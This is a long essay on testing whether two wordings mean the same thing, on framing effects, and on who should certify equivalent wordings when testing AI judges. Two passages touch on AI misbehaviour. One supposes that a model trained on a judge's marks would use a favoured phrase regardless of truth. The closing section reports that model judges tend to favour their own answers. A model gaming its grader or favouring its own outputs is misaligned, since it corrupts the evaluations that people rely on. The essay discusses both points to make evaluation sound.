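Fisher applies the cancellation test to the statement that a basketball player "missed 40% of his shots". The wording suggests that he missed a lot, but a speaker can add that 40% is pretty low without contradicting herself. She would contradict herself if she added that he made 70% of them.

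Several layers of meaning resist cancellation, so the result needs careful interpretation. "She has stopped smoking, and she never smoked" sounds contradictory because of a presupposition, while "Cheap but effective, not that there's any contrast" only sounds odd. Denying the sentence or turning it into a question, as described above, identifies the presupposition.

Changing the words then helps to separate the remaining cases. Replacing "but" with "and" removes the contrast, while replacing "some patients improved" with "a number of patients improved" keeps the suggestion that others didn't. Grice's singer is an exception, because the insult is conversational but depends entirely on the roundabout phrasing and would disappear if the reviewer wrote "sang". Fisher thinks that what speakers convey by choosing "missed 40%" over "made 60%" may work in the same way. Rewording can therefore remove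 an implication even when no single word carries it.

### The substitution test

The fourth test comes from the linguist Bart Geurts. Geurts, in *Goodness*, imagines a plane crash with 600 passengers, of whom 200 survived and 400 died. In this setting "200 people survived" and "400 people died" have the same truth conditions. But compare:

- "It's good that 200 people survived."
- "It's good that 400 people died."

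Most readers take these to contradict each other. If the embedded clauses meant exactly the same thing, swapping them should make no difference.

Geurts explains the clash by what each speaker implies about other outcomes. Praising a number usually suggests that more of the same would be at least as good, and at some point better. Let G(n) be how good it is that n people survive. The first speaker implies that G(m) ≥ G(n) whenever m is greater than n. The second speaker implies that more deaths would at some point be better. More deaths mean fewer survivors, so G(m) < G(n) for some m greater than n, which contradicts what the first speaker implies.

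The clash disappears with "It's good that more than 200 people survived" and "It's good that fewer than 400 people died". "Fewer than" reverses the scale, since "fewer than 300 died" is a stronger claim than "fewer than 400 died". Both speakers now imply that more survivors would be better. Geurts regards the inference as a default, and someone who thinks everything happens for the best could accept both of the original statements.

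In *Framing effects as a semantic puzzle*, Claus tested whether this explains people's reactions to such wordings. Eighty German-speaking students rated programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people, on a scale from 1 to 7. The median rating was 3 for "200 people will survive" and 2 for "400 people will die". With "more than 200 will survive" and "fewer than 400 will die", both medians were 3. In another experiment, 61 students chose between a certain outcome and a gamble. The certain outcome was chosen by 64% when it mentioned survivors and 43% when it mentioned deaths. With the "more than" and "fewer than" versions, the shares were 69% and 74%, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

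These results fit Geurts's account well, but they don't rule out the alternatives. As Claus acknowledges, "more than 200" might make 200 the standard of comparison and so present any outcome as a gain.

In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) doubt that the test settles how people ought to respond. They distinguish logical equivalence, where each statement entails the other, from information equivalence, where the two also give a listener the same information relevant to her decision. They accept that a difference in information can justify a different response, but find it unclear why a further difference in meaning should matter if the listener learns nothing relevant from it.

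This objection seems right for judges too. The clash in Geurts's example shows that "good" interacts differently with the two clauses, but a judge checking the number of casualties has no reason to grade them differently. Other constructions produce similar results. In a crowdsourced experiment, Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion (2017) found that clauses with the same truth conditions can contribute different meanings to the "if" part of a sentence about what would have happened. A strict enough substitution test would probably separate almost any two wordings, which leads back to Clark's view.

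The absence of a clash is also weak evidence that two wordings mean the same thing. "It's good that the drug may reduce strokes" doesn't clash with "It's good that the drug reduces strokes", even though the second claim is stronger. The clash test should come last because it is best at finding differences that remain after two wordings pass the entailment test.

### The stroke answer under the tests

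The table compares each rewording with A, "The drug may reduce strokes: 20 of 1,000 treated patients had one, against 30 of 1,000 on placebo."

| Wording | Does A entail it? | Does it entail A? | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: synonyms, new order | Yes | Yes | Emphasis and tone |
| C: "reduces" | No | Yes | None beyond certainty |
| D: counts of patients without a stroke | Yes | Yes | Fails the substitution test |
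| E: "may cut strokes by a third" | Yes | No | Can suggest a large benefit |
| F: "as any competent doctor will confirm" | No | Yes | The addition is an aside, and its tone discourages doubt |

B passes in both directions. It opens with the placebo group and puts the conclusion last, which shifts the emphasis, and "suffered a stroke" is slightly more sympathetic than "had one".

C gives the same figures as A in the same order and differs only in certainty. A doesn't entail C, because if the trial produced these results by luck and the drug does nothing, C is false but A is still acceptable as a cautious reading of the trial. Cancellation confirms that the extra certainty is part of what C states, since "The drug reduces strokes, but maybe it doesn't" undermines itself. A only suggests that the matter is open, since "The drug may reduce strokes, and in fact it does" is fine.

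D takes more care because it and A follow from each other by subtraction only if the numbers are exact. If "20 patients had a stroke" meant "at least 20", we couldn't tell whether 980 patients stayed free of stroke. Claus reports that in a 2014 study by Mandel, 64% of participants chose "at least" when asked how they had understood the numbers in a similar problem. But their only options were "exactly", "at least" and "at most", and they answered straight after making a decision that they might have wanted to justify. When Claus added "approximately" as an option and put other tasks between the decision and the question, preliminary results gave 79% for an exact reading and 6% for "at least". In a trial report that counts every patient, the numbers are surely meant to be exact.

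D still fails the substitution test. "It's good that 980 of 1,000 treated patients stayed free of stroke" sounds normal, but "It's good that 20 of 1,000 treated patients had a stroke" does not. Whether a patient also learns something from the choice of D, such as what results to expect from a drug like this, is a separate question that depends on how speakers choose between frames.

A implies E, but not the reverse. If the drug may be responsible for the difference between 30 strokes and 20, then it may cut strokes by a third. But other counts would give the same reduction, and E doesn't mention a trial.

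E can also suggest that the benefit is large. A speaker could cancel this suggestion by adding "which means one stroke fewer per hundred patients", and it remains if "by a third" becomes "by 33%". It is therefore a conversational implicature, which arises because the speaker gives the relative figure without the counts.

F entails A because it contains A word for word, but A does not entail F, since nothing in A concerns what doctors would confirm. Testing only whether the rewording entails A would therefore miss F's addition. It would also miss C's change, because C entails A too. E's change appears only in that test, because E does not entail A.

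### Why similarity scores can't replace the tests

Running these tests by hand is slow, and it is tempting to let a computer score how similar two wordings are. A common method uses embeddings. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and a program measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction:

sim(x, y) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u and v are the vectors for texts x and y. A score of 1 means they point in exactly the same direction.

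This score is the same whichever text comes first, but entailment often holds in only one direction. A entails E but E doesn't entail A, and no symmetrical score can express that. sim(A, B) also stays the same when the criterion changes, although B deserves A's grade for factual correctness and perhaps a lower one for writing. Comparing the two original vectors doesn't perform the remaining tests either, because they require someone to build a new sentence, by adding a denial, replacing a word or putting "It's good that" in front, and judge whether it makes sense.

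These limits would remain even if the embeddings were excellent. In practice, texts that closely resemble each other can also differ in important ways. Wahle shows that deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the advice. Kovatchev discusses two news reports with much the same vocabulary and structure, but one describes a 5% fall in Microsoft's share price before the market opened and the other a 4.7% fall in after-hours trading. Both examples concern shared words, and embeddings can register more than that, so the examples don't show how often an embedding would miss such differences.

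Choosing a cut-off is hard because any cut-off low enough to accept B also accepts every text that scores closer to A than B does. C changes only two of A's words, so it could easily be one of those texts.

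## When logically equivalent wordings carry different information

Wording A of the stroke answer counts the treated patients who had a stroke, and wording D counts those who did not. Psychologists call such logically equivalent descriptions of one fact "frames", and for more than forty years they have argued about whether a sensible person may respond differently to two of them. Participants in their studies mostly chose treatments or rated products and players, but a judge who gives A an 8 and D a 9 is responding to frames in much the same way.

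### Why framing effects looked irrational

Under description invariance, the principle Fisher refined, equivalent descriptions should get the same response. Most researchers accepted the principle without her conditions. McKenzie and colleagues quote a 1990 paper by the psychologist Amos Tversky and others that calls it "normatively unassailable", meaning that nobody could reasonably reject it as a standard. People violate it in two main kinds of experiment.

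In attribute framing, people evaluate one thing on one dimension. For example, some participants read that 85% of patients given a new treatment for a rare disease survive at least five years, and others read that 15% die within five years. Participants rate the treatment higher when they read about survival. People also prefer beef described as "75% lean" to beef described as "25% fat".

In risky-choice framing, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. The best-known example is the disease problem, which Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Without action, the disease will kill 600 people. Each participant chose between two programmes, worded in one of two ways:

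| | Gain frame | Loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| Certain programme | 200 people will be saved | 400 people will die |
| Gamble | 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will be | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 people will |

Both programmes save 200 people on average, since 1/3 × 600 = 200, and the two columns seem to describe the same pair of programmes. Yet *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (2018) reports that 72% of participants chose the certain programme in the gain frame and 78% chose the gamble in the loss frame.

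The case for calling this irrational is that a programme that is better by a person's own values is better under either wording. Experimenters assign people to frames at random, so both groups should choose the better programme about equally often. When they don't, the wording must have led some people to choose the worse one. This argument is attractive because it lets us detect a mistake without knowing which programme is better. Tversky and Kahneman concluded in 1986 that no single theory could be right both about how people choose and about how they should choose.

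The argument assumes that both frames give people the same information and that one option is better than the other. Critics have challenged both assumptions.

### How the choice of a frame leaks information

Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing effects and rationality* that a listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent statements, because she also learns which one the speaker said. For example, "the doctor said that 85% survive" is not equivalent to "the doctor said that 15% die", even though the doctor's two statements are equivalent. Sher and McKenzie accept the argument for description invariance that whatever follows from one equivalent statement follows from the other, but they apply it only to the statements themselves.

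Any fact has endlessly many equivalent descriptions. A cup that is a quarter full is also three-quarters empty, and twice as full as a cup that is an eighth full. Speakers don't choose among these at random. If a speaker's wording depends on what they know or think, a listener can learn something about what they know or think from the wording. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage.

They also put the argument in symbols. Let H be a background fact that matters to the listener, and let a and b be two equivalent frames. If speakers use a more often when H is true, so that

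P(a | H) > P(a | not H),

then by Bayes' theorem

P(H | a) > P(H | b).

In one of their experiments, participants rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white sides, and others had a die with five black sides and one white. The experimenters had secretly weighted the dice to produce more varied results. Sometimes black and white each came up three times, which is more blacks than expected from a die with one black side. In those cases, 83% of people with one black side described the result by the number of blacks, but only 36% of people with five black sides did so.

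Suppose a listener thinks the two dice are equally likely. If she hears "black came up three times out of six", the probability that the die has one black side is 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. If she hears "white came up three times out of six", the probability is 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21%. Both sentences report the same rolls, but they support different conclusions about the die.

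The experiment illustrates a general tendency of speakers to mention whatever exceeds a reference point, which is the normal, expected or previous level. In McKenzie and Nelson's 2003 studies, people were more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it had previously been full, and listeners inferred its earlier state from the description.

Sher and McKenzie repeated this with real water. Each participant poured water from a full cup into an empty one, leaving the same amount in each, and was then asked to place either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked spot. Those asked for a half-empty cup more often chose the one that had started full. Questionnaires showed that participants hadn't guessed the experiment's purpose.

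A speaker's choice of frame can also reveal their attitude. In a 1989 study by Duchon and colleagues, participants acting as supervisors gave more money to a research team described as having 30 successes in 50 projects than to one described as having 20 failures in 50. Sher and McKenzie described either a brilliant team or a hopeless one, with the same success rate, and asked participants to report on it to a supervisor. Those who had read about the brilliant team were much more likely to report its successes. A supervisor who hears about successes therefore has some reason to think the speaker admires the team.

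A patient who doesn't know how well other treatments work can rationally prefer a treatment described as having "85% survival" to one described as having "15% mortality". A doctor who thought the survival rate was poor would be more likely to mention deaths, so the patient can infer that 85% is probably good.

A listener can infer less from a doctor's choice to mention survival if doctors would usually mention it anyway. In *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components*, people describing a fixed situation consistently preferred to mention the larger part, and the size of a part affected their choice more than whether it had grown. A doctor may therefore say "85% survive" mainly because 85 is more than 15. An unusual frame is more informative. People normally describe cups by how full they are, and McKenzie and Nelson's listeners drew a stronger conclusion from "half empty"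 than from "half full".

### Do these inferences cause the effect?

Listeners might draw sensible inferences from a frame but still rate things differently for another reason, such as the pleasant associations of "survive". In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the inference from the frame. They described a basketball player who either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots.

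Their first experiment had three groups. The first rated the player's value to a team, and rated him higher after reading "made". The second read one of the two frames and estimated how often a typical player scores. Their estimates tended to be lower after "made", which makes 40% look better by comparison. Each person in the third group received one of these estimates as background information, along with a description that gave both the 40% and the 60%. This group saw no difference in framing, but people given an estimate from the "made" frame still rated the player higher, so the inference alone was enough to produce the effect.

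The second experiment found a much smaller framing effect among people who knew a lot about basketball than among people who knew little. Someone who already knows how often players score doesn't need a hint from the wording. Describing a medical treatment by survival or death had an equally strong effect at every level of basketball knowledge, so the knowledgeable participants weren't just harder to influence in general.

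These experiments make a good case that inference contributes to attribute framing, but they don't show that it is the only cause. Even if inference can produce the effect alone, pleasant or unpleasant associations may also contribute when people see an ordinary frame. The researchers also couldn't assign people to be basketball experts, though the medical comparison rules out the most obvious alternative explanation.

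### Other replies, and the trouble with risky choices

A different reply is that participants don't understand the frames as equivalent. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, more may live, and if "400 people will die" means at least 400, more may die. The certain programme is then better in the gain frame than in the loss frame, so it makes sense to choose it more often there. Mandel found in 2014 that people who read the numbers as "at least" showed the usual framing effect, while those who read them as exact did not. A minority who read them as "at most" showed the opposite effect.

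This can't be the whole explanation. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* describes two experiments with 506 people, in which a $600 investment had gone bad and the certain option was described as keeping "exactly" a third of the money or losing "exactly" two-thirds. In the first experiment, 75% chose the certain option in the gain frame and 51% in the loss frame. In the second, 65% and 48% did. The standardised effect size across both was 0.42, compared with 0.57 in an earlier analysis of 80 similar studies. Participants who scored higher on tests of reflective thinking were no less affected, so carelessness doesn't explain much either.

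Kühberger pointed out in 1995 that the certain programme is only half described. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, while the gamble's description gives both possible outcomes. When he completed the sentence with "and 400 people will not be saved", the framing effect disappeared. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* reports that leaving out half of the gamble's description also changes the effect radically. The missing half clearly matters, but it is less clear why, because adding it both removes an ambiguity and mentions losses to people who had read only about gains.

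McKenzie and colleagues reject the assumption that one option must be better. A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she prefers one or values them exactly equally. Real preferences often aren't complete. Suppose she judges options on two qualities, and a point of the first is worth somewhere between two and three points of the second. She should prefer an option that scores 5 and 5 to one that scores 4 and 6, because she gains at least two points' worth and gives up one. If the other option scores 4 and 7.5 instead, she gives up 2.5 points, and her values don't determine which is better. She doesn't value the two exactly equally either, because then raising 7.5 to 7.6 would make her prefer that option, and it doesn't. If she chooses one option under one frame and the other under another, neither choice is a mistake.

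A rubric without weights, such as one for "overall quality", leaves a judge in this position. But the defence works less well for judges than for patients. A patient who lets the wording settle an open question is choosing only for herself, while a judge who does so gives two students different grades for equivalent answers. The student with the lower grade can fairly complain, even if each grade is defensible alone. McKenzie and colleagues accept a related point, that two harmless choices can combine into a result plainly worse than another available combination.

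Information leakage is the strongest reply for attribute framing, but it has not been shown to explain the disease problem, and Sher and McKenzie say they do not know whether it does. In one of their unpublished experiments, participants read full descriptions of both programmes, chose one, and then described both to a committee. The certain programme was described in terms of lives saved by 81% of those who preferred it and 48% of those who preferred the gamble. So the wording of the certain programme can reveal which programme the speaker prefers.

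But the participants described the gamble in mixed terms, as a chance that 600 would be saved and a chance that 600 would die, whereas both programmes in the disease problem have the same frame. To defend people's choices, one would have to show what a speaker reveals by describing both options as gains, and why this is a reason to choose the certain one. In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had shown this.

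### When the speaker isn't trying to help

If people respond to frames because a speaker's choice of wording conveys information, the effect should disappear when the wording is chosen at random. Leong (2020), in *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture*, tested this with 439 students. Some read that a computer had randomly chosen how to describe the basketball player, while others read that a fellow recruiter had chosen the wording. Both groups rated the player higher after "made 40%", with no detectable difference in the size of the effect.

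In two further experiments, a friend described a package of beef whose torn label left only "lean" or only "fat" legible. The friend's wording was therefore less informative when it repeated the legible description than when the friend chose the missing one. This difference had no detectable effect on participants' ratings.

Leong suspects that people draw these inferences too automatically for explicit knowledge to correct them. This may explain why people respond to a frame even when they know it is random, but the response is still an error by the leakage account's own standard.

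People adapted much better in a game that Leong and McKenzie, in *Friend or Foe?*, ran with 73 pairs of students. In each round, a messenger saw two cups of water and described one of them, the target, to a partner by how full or how empty it was. The partner then guessed whether the target was fuller or emptier than the other cup, which only the messenger could see. For the first 16 rounds, both players scored a point if the guess was right. For the next 16, the partner still scored for a right guess, but the messenger scored for a wrong one. Leong's dissertation gives the full results:

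| | Interests aligned | Interests opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger used "full" when the target was fuller | 76% | 58% |
| Messenger used "full" when the target was emptier | 27% | 60% |
| Partner guessed "fuller" after "full" | 76% | 51% |
| Partner guessed "fuller" after "empty" | 33% | 50% |

The target was fuller in half of the rounds. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the target was fuller, given a "full" message, was 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.27), or 74%, when interests were aligned. When interests were opposed, it was 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.60), or 49%, which is no better than guessing. In that case, the partners stopped relying on the frame.

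The game has some weaknesses. The opposed rounds always came second, and the partners guessed about cups instead of evaluating anything. Part of the pattern in the aligned rounds may also come from the similarity between "full" and "fuller". When Leong asked another 49 pairs about the hidden cup instead of the target, they were as likely to settle on the opposite code as on the usual one.

Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, studied preferences directly, using frames such as "a 90% chance of winning" and "a 10% chance of losing". Across six experiments with 1,211 people, the framing effect shrank consistently when the speaker and listener were made competitors, but only sometimes when the speaker's freedom to choose a frame was limited. People therefore seem better at distrusting an opponent than at allowing for limits on a speaker's choice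 of words.

### Inferring a belief without adopting it

A listener can work out what a speaker believes without having good reason to believe it too. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, with sentences such as "Girls do just as well as boys at math". The sentence means that the two groups are equal, but using boys as the standard suggests that they are better.

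In their first experiment, 597 American adults read a short report on test results, with either girls or boys as the standard. They then had to choose whether girls or boys were naturally more skilled at math, and copied out the part of the report that had influenced them most. Among those who did not copy a statement of equality, 77% chose boys when boys were the standard and 35% when girls were. Among those who did copy one, the figures were 51% and 29%.

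Participants also took a test of how well they understood such implications. They read about journalists with known prejudices about two fictional peoples, and said which sentence a journalist would choose or what a journalist's choice of sentence revealed. Participants who, in the math task, had chosen the group presented as the standard averaged 80% on this test, and the others averaged 70%. So people who understood the implication better were more likely to adopt it.

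Some people seem to have noticed the implication and rejected it. Those who cited a statement of equality did as well on the test as those who didn't, but the wording affected them less. When the report compared children from Montana and Wyoming, who have no particular reputation for math, citing a statement no longer made a significant difference. Holmes and colleagues conclude that people discount an implication when it matches a stereotype, though they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect.

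A judge should be able to detect the implication, but whether it should affect the grade depends on the criterion. The writer's apparent belief that boys are better matters if the rubric covers fairness of tone, but not if it covers only whether the answer reports the test results correctly, because those results came from about seven million students and the wording adds nothing to them.

### Framing effects in language models

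Some language models are very sensitive to how a prompt is framed. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), models from several families chose between two options in response to two logically equivalent versions of a prompt. They chose the second option in 4.3% of responses to one version and 68.8% of responses to the other, with 1,640 responses to each.

If a model treated the frame as a hint about missing facts, giving it those facts should reduce the frame's effect. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) let models read up to four of seven information cards before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. The gap between gain and loss wording shrank in most models, but it fell within ten percentage points in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and card limit, and two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points. More context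 therefore doesn't reliably remove the gap. The study is an imperfect test of leakage, though, because most of the added details counted against the gamble and may not have supplied the facts a frame might suggest.

All six models answered without reasoning first. The paper cites a 2026 study by Ge and colleagues, which found that reasoning models are largely unaffected by whether a choice is framed as a gain or a loss. A reasoning model may therefore be a safer judge in this respect, but these studies measured the models' own choices, not how they graded other people's answers.

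### What a frame is worth to a judge

A frame gives a judge evidence about the facts only if the writer chose it to inform the reader, the judge lacks the figures it hints at, and the hint concerns something the criterion covers. Wording D meets neither of the first two conditions.

D gives both results, 980 of 1,000 patients on the drug and 970 of 1,000 on placebo. "Stayed free of stroke" might mainly suggest to a reader that 980 is high compared with some reference point, but the placebo group already provides the relevant comparison. The judge already has the information it needs, like the basketball expert who knows how often players score or the customer in Fisher's example who has already tried on the dress.

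The judge also can't assume that the writer is trying to help it, because students and models both benefit from a high grade, whether or not they deserve it. If a judge gave extra marks for "stayed free of stroke", a model trained on those marks would use the phrase for good and bad drugs alike. The phrase would then carry only as much information as "full" in the second half of the cup game. Even an honest writer might choose the phrase only because 980 is the larger number. D should therefore get the same grades as A for factual correctness and certainty, and a judge that changes either grade is over-sensitive.

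Suppose instead that D left out the placebo group and said only that "980 of 1,000 treated patients stayed free of stroke". A doctor reading this in a colleague's note could reasonably take the wording as a slight sign that 980 was a good result, but a judge grading an answer should give the wording little or no weight. The missing comparison is a better reason to change the grade, if the rubric covers completeness or support for the claim.

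To grade usefulness to the patient, the judge should instead ask what she, as the listener, would infer from the frame and whether it is true. She may reasonably assume that the answer was written to help her, and she probably doesn't know how many people have strokes without the drug. D could therefore suggest to her that unusually many treated patients avoided a stroke. That fits the trial, where 980 of 1,000 patients stayed free of stroke with the drug and 970 without it. If the results had been the other way round, "970 of 1,000 treated patients stayed free of stroke" would be accurate but could leave her thinking that the drug had helped, and a judge of usefulness should lower the grade for that.

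These conditions also affect how to test a judge. If a researcher swaps frames automatically, the choice of frame carries no information about the drug, but a judge given only one version cannot detect this. When an answer includes the figures for both groups, as A and D do, the choice of frame no longer justifies a different grade for factual correctness.

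## Decide who certifies that two wordings are equivalent

Someone has to decide whether wordings A and D of the stroke answer deserve the same grade for factual correctness. Testing a judge can require hundreds of these decisions, and each determines in advance whether a changed verdict will count as an error. The candidates are a logician, the judge itself after reflection, ordinary readers, subject experts, the rubric's author, and another model.

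### The logician

A logician certifies two wordings as equivalent if each entails the other. Anyone can check the reasoning, and the result doesn't depend on taste. A logician will reject wording C because it drops "may", even if it sounds natural.

But entailment doesn't depend on the rubric. The logician accepts B even if the rubric covers writing quality, and rejects E even if the rubric covers only factual correctness.

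Strict entailment also excludes many of the rewordings that people produce. In *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*, Dolan and Brockett (2005) describe collecting 5,801 sentence pairs from news stories for Microsoft. They decided against requiring full entailment in both directions because that would have left only nearly identical sentences, such as two that differed mainly in using "however" or "but".

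### The judge on reflection

Kahneman and Tversky let the person making the choice decide whether two wordings are equivalent. In 1986 they wrote that two descriptions should lead to the same choice if the decision maker would, on reflection, see them as describing the same problem. Kahneman added in 2000 that she should consider both versions and decide whether they differ enough to justify different choices. If she decides they don't but has chosen differently, she has been inconsistent by her own standard. This test doesn't require anyone to settle what "200 people will be saved" means.

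Fisher calls this the reflection test and doubts that we should accept it, because seeing both wordings together can change how a person understands each one. Someone who reads only that a basketball player "made 40% of his shots", or only that he "missed 60%", might take the number to mean "at least", as some readers of the disease problem did. On that reading, the player who "made 40%" could be better. Someone who sees both sentences may instead read the numbers as exact and call the descriptions equivalent, but she is then comparing different interpretations from the ones her ratings were based on.

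Fisher suggests that people may not notice or mention such a change because they may not have enough access to their own interpretations. Their answers could therefore look inconsistent even to themselves. She acknowledges that this is speculative and needs testing.

Druckman's *Evaluating framing effects* relies on the comparison that Fisher distrusts. Druckman gave some people the disease problem in both formats at once and used their choices as a baseline for measuring how far each format alone shifts preferences. If Fisher is right, seeing both formats is just a third context, and there is no special reason to treat it as neutral.

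A second text can also affect how models label the first. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models labelled court opinions and dissents, and every model agreed more with human annotators when it read both texts from a case together than when it read them separately. The humans had also read them together, so this doesn't show that joint reading is more accurate, and a dissent is not a rewording of the opinion. But it suggests that a certifier who sees two versions may read them differently from a judge who sees one.

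### What people say about their own answers

Kahneman and Tversky reported that people who gave conflicting answers to the disease problem were puzzled and wanted to be consistent. According to McKenzie and colleagues, Kahneman and Tversky offered anecdotes but no data for this.

Frisch (1989), in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, gave 31 students nine pairs of problems. She then showed them both problems in each pair and asked whether they should treat the two the same. In the disease problem, 65% had responded differently to the two versions, but only 10% said they should respond differently. Frisch called this a "true" framing effect. In another pair, students priced a bottle of 1950s wine, once as its seller and once as a buyer. 77% gave different prices, and 80% said the situations deserved different treatment. She called this a "pseudo" framing effect.

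Her later results were less clear. McKenzie and colleagues report that in her 1993 paper, among people who showed the effect in the disease problem, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said the frames should be treated alike. The 1989 percentages imply that about 20 students responded differently to the two frames and 3 thought they should, so at least 17 of those 20, or 85%, thought the frames should be treated alike. Estimates for the same problem therefore range from 47% to at least 85%.

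McKenzie and colleagues also describe three experiments of their own, which they had not yet published separately. They tested whether people would accept description invariance once someone explained it, since people should be more willing to follow a truly rational principle when they understand it better.

In the first experiment, a doctor could say either that a treatment cured 80% of patients or that 20% remained sick. A pie chart showed that these were the same result. Participants said whether being influenced by the doctor's wording would be a mistake for a patient or in her best interest. Some first read an argument that only the objective outcome matters, some read an argument that doctors tend to use negative wording for poor results, and others read both or neither. Just over half thought the influence was in the patient's interest, and the arguments made no significant difference.

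In the second, people rated how lean or fatty some ground beef was compared with other beef on the market. They saw it described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat", and 45% gave different ratings. When the researchers put the descriptions side by side, 15% of participants changed their ratings, mostly to make them match. Participants then rated how reasonable it was to respond differently, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6:

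| | Before the arguments | After both arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| People who had rated the beef differently | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| People who had rated it the same | 3.3 | 4.4 |

Only 2% changed their ratings of the beef after reading the arguments.

The third experiment used a version of the disease problem. In the gain frame, 71% chose the certain programme, compared with 55% in the loss frame, and about 20% of participants changed their choice between frames. Participants rated how reasonable it was to respond differently to the two frames, on a scale from −3 to 3. Those who had changed their choice gave a score of 1.3, and the others gave 0.1. This time, the argument against invariance was that a person can reasonably see one problem from several perspectives, but neither it nor the argument for invariance had much effect. These figures cover only the 53% of participants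 who correctly answered a question about the arguments.

McKenzie and colleagues warn that their results may depend on how they worded the arguments, and they cite a 2022 study by Nielsen and Rehbeck that used another approach and got rather different results. Their experiments are still good evidence that many people don't accept description invariance as a general rule. They are weaker evidence about grading, because a judge who has both groups' results doesn't need the hint that a patient might take from the wording.

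In both the beef and disease experiments, people who had responded differently to the two wordings found doing so more reasonable than the others did. Perhaps they responded differently because they thought it reasonable, or perhaps they were defending what they had done. A judge reviewing its own changed verdict could be similarly biased toward defending it. Its finding that nothing relevant differed between the wordings would be useful evidence of an error, but a finding that something did differ shouldn't settle the matter.

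### Ordinary readers

Ordinary readers are a natural choice because most answers are written for them, and they agree with each other fairly well. Two of Dolan and Brockett's raters judged whether each pair was "semantically equivalent", and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on 84% of pairs. The raters accepted 67% of pairs overall, and two people accepting pairs at random at that rate would agree 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33²). Kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.62. In Kovatchev and colleagues' collection, ten crowdworkers judged each of 520 pairs, with 87% agreement and an average kappa of 0.67.

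The standard behind these figures was loose. Crowdworkers in Kovatchev's study also judged entailment, and in only 64% of the accepted paraphrase pairs did the two sentences entail each other. In 28%, only one sentence entailed the other, and in 8% neither did. For example, 80% of the workers accepted "girls have higher chance of getting a good school education" as a paraphrase of a sentence saying that girls get one. Someone who accepts that change might well accept C's change from "may reduce" to "reduces".

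Stricter instructions don't necessarily help. When Dolan and Brockett added a checkbox for cases where one sentence fully entailed the other, their raters became frustrated and agreed less. When they listed grammatical changes to ignore, agreement collapsed in most cases. But a firm rule about pronouns, which required raters to treat "the company" and the company's name as equivalent, did help. Cohn, Callison-Burch and Lapata (2008), in *Constructing Corpora for Development and Evaluation of Paraphrase Systems*, also obtained high agreement with a definition based on matching individual words. Readers seem to agree more on concrete questions, but a tester still has to measure how well they agree about something like certainty.

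Annotation guidelines settle hard cases by convention. The first two columns of the table below come from Kovatchev's guidelines, and the third gives a criterion that would need the opposite rule.

| Pair | Ruling | Criterion needing the opposite rule |
|---|---|---|
| "They were 9" / "They were around 10" | Same | Precision of figures |
| "They got married last year" / "in 2004" | Different, because the reader must know when someone said it | Correct dates, if the judge knows when the answer was written |
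| "The U.S.-led invasion of Iraq" / "liberation" | Different | Whether the answer identifies the right event, regardless of tone |
| "I want some fresh air" / "Could you open the window?" | Different | Whether a listener would know what to do |

These rulings are sensible for building a general collection of paraphrases. But a tester who uses them for a judge with a narrower criterion will flag some correct verdicts as errors and miss some real errors.

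### Experts and the author of the rubric

Experts notice factual differences that other readers miss. Kovatchev's guidelines accept "heart attacks" and "sudden coronary thromboses" as a term and its definition. A cardiologist would probably object, because some heart attacks happen without a clot.

But an expert may know too much to notice what a wording leaves out. A doctor reading that a drug "may cut strokes by a third" can supply the usual risk of stroke from memory, and so may find E as informative as A. A patient can't do this. Experts are the right people to certify that two versions state the same medical facts, but not that patients will understand both the same way.

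The rubric's author knows what was meant to count under it, which a general definition of paraphrase can't specify. But authors can read their intentions into a rubric that doesn't express them, and an author who also built the judge has a reason to find a difference between two wordings whenever the judge changes its verdict. It is safer for the author to clarify the rubric in writing before the test and let other people apply it.

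### Another model

A model can check thousands of pairs cheaply, and some studies rely on one. *Guarding the Meaning* filtered paraphrases with a small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, after checking it on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. Those ratings measure only general similarity, which can stay high even when a single changed word makes a request unsafe.

*How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) tested models on a closer task, sorting five answers into groups with the same meaning. Two experts did the same for 100 sets and discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. The models' scores for these groupings matched the experts' exactly in 66% of cases and came within one point in 91%. Kappa was 0.79, but this version gives partial credit for near misses. The 66% is more relevant to a tester who needs a yes or no for each pair.

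The model that wrote a rewording should not certify it. If it treats "may" as padding, it will drop the word while rewriting and then miss the change when it checks. The judge under test shouldn't certify pairs either. A judge that can't distinguish "may reduce" from "reduces" would label them equivalent, give them the same grade, and get credit for consistency.

Some evidence for this caution comes from research on self-preference, the tendency of model judges to favour their own answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with humans and with unrelated judges, and found that most favoured answers from their own model or a related one. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persisted even when judges followed a rubric, and was stronger when they recognised an answer as their own.

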